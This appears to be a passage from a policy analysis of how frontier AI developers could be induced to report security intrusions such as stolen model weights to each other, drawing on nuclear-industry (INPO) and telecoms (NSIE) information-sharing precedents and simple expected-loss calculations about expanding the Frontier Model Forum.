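Members learn very little from another member's silence. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of a serious intrusion in any year. An honest member will then have nothing to report in 90% of years. If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be honest or to hide everything, one silent year raises A's estimate that B is hiding intrusions only from 50% to 53%. It would take 21 silent years to reach 90%. The group also can't expel everyone who has been silent for a year, because it would lose nearly all its honest members.

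A reporting quota would not solve this either. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when a group measures contributions by volume, members may find it convenient to submit raw events. B could meet its quota by reporting a thousand blocked emails and never mention the stolen password.

Whether the threat of expulsion works also depends on how candid a member thinks the others are. If B thinks the other five are hiding their intrusions, it gains almost nothing from membership, so expulsion would be little punishment. Either candour or silence can therefore persist once members expect it.

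Naghizadeh and Liu suggest having an outside assessor judge each firm's honesty from what it can observe of the firm's security, and publish its judgments, which may be wrong. The firms then treat any firm suspected of concealing information less well in later rounds. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms can come close to full disclosure this way if they are patient enough. The same can work without an assessor if the firms tell each other whom they suspect.

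The punishments have to be mild, though, because the assessor will sometimes accuse honest firms. If each honest firm has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused in a given year, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six honest members will be. The proof also assumes that the assessor catches a firm that is concealing something more often than not. But someone looking at B from outside might notice an outdated server and would probably not notice that attackers had copied a model's weights over two weekends.

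### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. INPO sends experienced plant staff to evaluate each plant and keeps the evaluations confidential. It also collects reports of minor events and equipment failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reports in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) that INPO shares this data with all its members but gives the NRC only a limited form of it.

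Operators have little anonymity within INPO. It holds an annual conference for their chief executives and senior nuclear managers. In a closed session, the chief executives see a ranking of operators from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The ranking puts pressure on the weakest operators because their peers can identify them.

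*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to industry leaders' belief that a serious accident at any plant would hurt them all, because the public might turn against nuclear power and regulators could impose expensive changes on every reactor.

The law adds a financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the other operators must contribute through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. This resembles the charge Gordon and colleagues proposed, and it gives every operator a stake in the others' mistakes. The commentator Jack Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so an expelled operator would lose much more than some useful reports.

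Operators also have fewer serious secrets to protect. They must notify the NRC of significant events immediately and send a detailed report within 60 days, and the NRC publishes these unless they contain sensitive security information. A plant that has had a serious failure therefore can't hide it from its peers by withholding it from INPO. Through INPO, peers also learn about smaller events that an operator could have kept to itself.

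Competition also matters less among nuclear operators. Many electricity companies have served separate regions, and a household usually can't switch to another reactor after reading about a faulty valve. Because all these conditions were present together, it is hard to tell how much of the candour came from common fate and how much from inspectors, insurers and the regulator. An AI developer that copied only the closed meeting would leave out most of the conditions that encouraged honesty.

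### Telecoms companies in closed meetings

Telecoms companies are a better test because they compete for the same customers. In 1991 the US government and ten companies began to meet through two Network Security Information Exchanges (NSIEs), one for the government and one for the companies. The National Communications System's *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001) describes joint meetings about every two months, at which members were expected to discuss new intrusions, weaknesses and hackers' methods.

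Member organisations signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their representatives needed security clearances. Representatives could share most of what was said only with colleagues who needed to know, much as under AMBER+STRICT. But the National Communications System considered trust between the representatives more important than these rules. When an attack couldn't wait for the next meeting, they telephoned each other.

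The group still kept some anonymity. The National Communications System also maintained a database of known weaknesses and removed anything that could identify who had reported them, so members could be candid in meetings without leaving a permanent written record of who had been vulnerable.

European countries set up similar exchanges, and ENISA's *Good Practice Guide Network Security Information Exchanges* (2009) explains how they built trust. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based the guide partly on answers from seven countries. New members usually needed unanimous approval. Representatives couldn't send a substitute, because a stranger in the room would make the others more guarded. Most exchanges could ask a company to leave if its representatives missed three meetings in a row, and in Switzerland breaking the nondisclosure agreement could lead to exclusion.

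These rules punish absence and leaks, which the others can see. They don't punish a representative who attends every meeting and hides an intrusion.

Companies had two better reasons to talk. Governments brought intelligence they couldn't get elsewhere, and the companies' networks connected to each other. One large British telecoms company told ENISA that after fixing a weakness in its own network, it could not make a commercially valuable connection to other providers without sharing what it had found.

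CISA's *Network Security Information Exchange* (2021) described the US exchange as still active thirty years after it began. But neither this document nor the earlier guides count the intrusions that members reported, and the people who ran the exchanges supplied much of the evidence for their success.

Government involvement may also have limited candour elsewhere in the industry. In 2026 eight competitors, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, founded a private exchange called the C2 ISAC. T-Mobile's security chief, Mark Clancy, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had shared too little in the older Communications ISAC, which is part of CISA, and had held back apparently minor activity that turned out to belong to larger attacks. He said companies could be "a little more raw and early in sharing information" without officials in the discussion.

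ENISA found a similar reluctance towards regulators, and one of its sources said an exchange had failed because a regulator was present. Yet the US telecoms regulator joined the NSIE after signing the nondisclosure agreement, and the FBI was also a member. What officials do after a meeting may matter more than whether they attend.

Clancy also described why competitors need each other. Criminals use devices called SIM boxes to send spam calls and messages. A box may sit on T-Mobile's network while the server that controls it sits on another company's, so neither company can understand the operation alone.

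### Which conditions AI developers share

| | Nuclear operators | Telecoms companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's failure hurt the rest? | Yes, through public fear and shared liability | Often, because their networks connect | Sometimes, but rivals may also gain customers |
| Do they compete directly? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Who might notice a hidden failure? | INPO's evaluators and the regulator | Sometimes another network | Sometimes a cloud host |
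| What does an expelled member lose? | Probably its insurance | Contacts and sometimes government intelligence | The other members' reports |

AI developers resemble telecoms companies more than nuclear operators. They compete, but the same attackers target them, and several may use the same chips. A member that hosts another developer's models might also notice an intrusion that developer hasn't mentioned.

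The developers' fates are less closely tied than those of companies in the nuclear industry. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats, after the breaches that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused. A catastrophe involving one developer's model could well bring strict rules for all of them. So far, though, the consequences have mostly fallen on individual companies. The US order of June 2026 took only Anthropic's models offline, and the theft of B's weights might send B's customers to A.

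Developers also don't have to insure each other. Regulatory pressure is growing, but California's law requires B to report the theft of its weights only if somebody is hurt, so the other members may never hear of it from the authorities. INPO could rely on public reports of serious events and concentrate on minor ones, but the Forum has to rely on voluntary reports for both.

The developers may eventually get something more like INPO. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If that body sent specialists to examine each member's security logs, it could catch hidden intrusions that an outside assessor would miss. If it only wrote standards, it would not address the monitoring problem.

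These comparisons partly weaken the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument. Direct competitors do tell each other about attacks, and the telecoms companies did so without hiding who was speaking. It is less clear that they would admit a theft as damaging as B's when nobody else was likely to find out.

### From six companies to twelve

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced a pilot with outside companies, which it planned to start with other frontier AI developers. The pilot would widen the agreement without adding board seats. Newcomers would be easier to exclude than the companies that fund and govern the Forum.

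Doubling the group from six members to twelve would not solve the problem of anonymity. For a journalist with no other information, it would add at most one bit of uncertainty about which member is the victim. If the journalist thinks each newcomer is only a fifth as likely to be the victim as each original member, the gain falls to about 0.65 bits. A member other than the victim would have eleven candidates instead of five, a gain of 1.14 bits.

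Once somebody reads the report, the gain depends on who the newcomers are. D could identify B with certainty from the version of B's report without dates or the outage. If three of the six newcomers also rent their data centres, use Brand X chips and sell a coding assistant, D now has four candidates, but if none of them matches on all three, D still knows it was B.

The newcomers that hide B best are therefore those most like it, which are probably also its closest rivals. In the earlier figures, five rivals could cost B $3 million each, or $15 million in total. Eleven equally harmful rivals could cost it $33 million. If the report is so heavily redacted that rivals can only guess at B's identity, each has a one-in-eleven chance of being right instead of one in five, but B's expected loss is still $3 million because the larger potential loss offsets the lower chance of a correct guess.

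More recipients also make a leak more likely. Stricter confidentiality left a 1% chance that customers, investors or people who might sue would identify B, or about 0.2% for each of the five recipients. With eleven recipients, the chance is about 2.2%. The total expected loss from a redacted report rises from $3.85 million to about $4.9 million, just under the $5 million benefit.

The better argument for expansion is that newcomers bring their own threat data. If each is as useful as an original member, B's future membership is worth $220 million instead of $100 million, and B has more to lose from expulsion. But sending the full account to eleven close rivals would leave B about $26.6 million worse off, so it would report only if the chance of discovery were above 12%, up from 9%. If each newcomer could do only $1 million of harm, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Overlapping reports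 would make the newcomers less valuable than this calculation assumes.

The most useful newcomers would be companies that see many attacks but compete little with the existing members. Nvidia might be one, since it could also fix flaws in its own chips. But readers of an anonymous report about stolen model weights would rarely suspect a chip maker, so adding one would hardly make the victim harder to identify. ENISA also found that telecoms providers were wary of admitting their suppliers to information exchanges, because suppliers might use sensitive information commercially. It found that exchanges could arrange controlled contact with suppliers instead.

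Four years after it began, the US telecoms exchange added Boeing and Bank of America to see how they would affect the meetings. They did no apparent harm, and in 1997 the exchange opened to every company on the government's telecoms advisory committee. Eleven more joined, but some never named a representative and others attended only sporadically. The existing members' trust survived, but they still doubted that the exchange would work with a much larger group. The Forum could likewise add one or two newcomers first and send them redacted reports while the original six continue to exchange full accounts.
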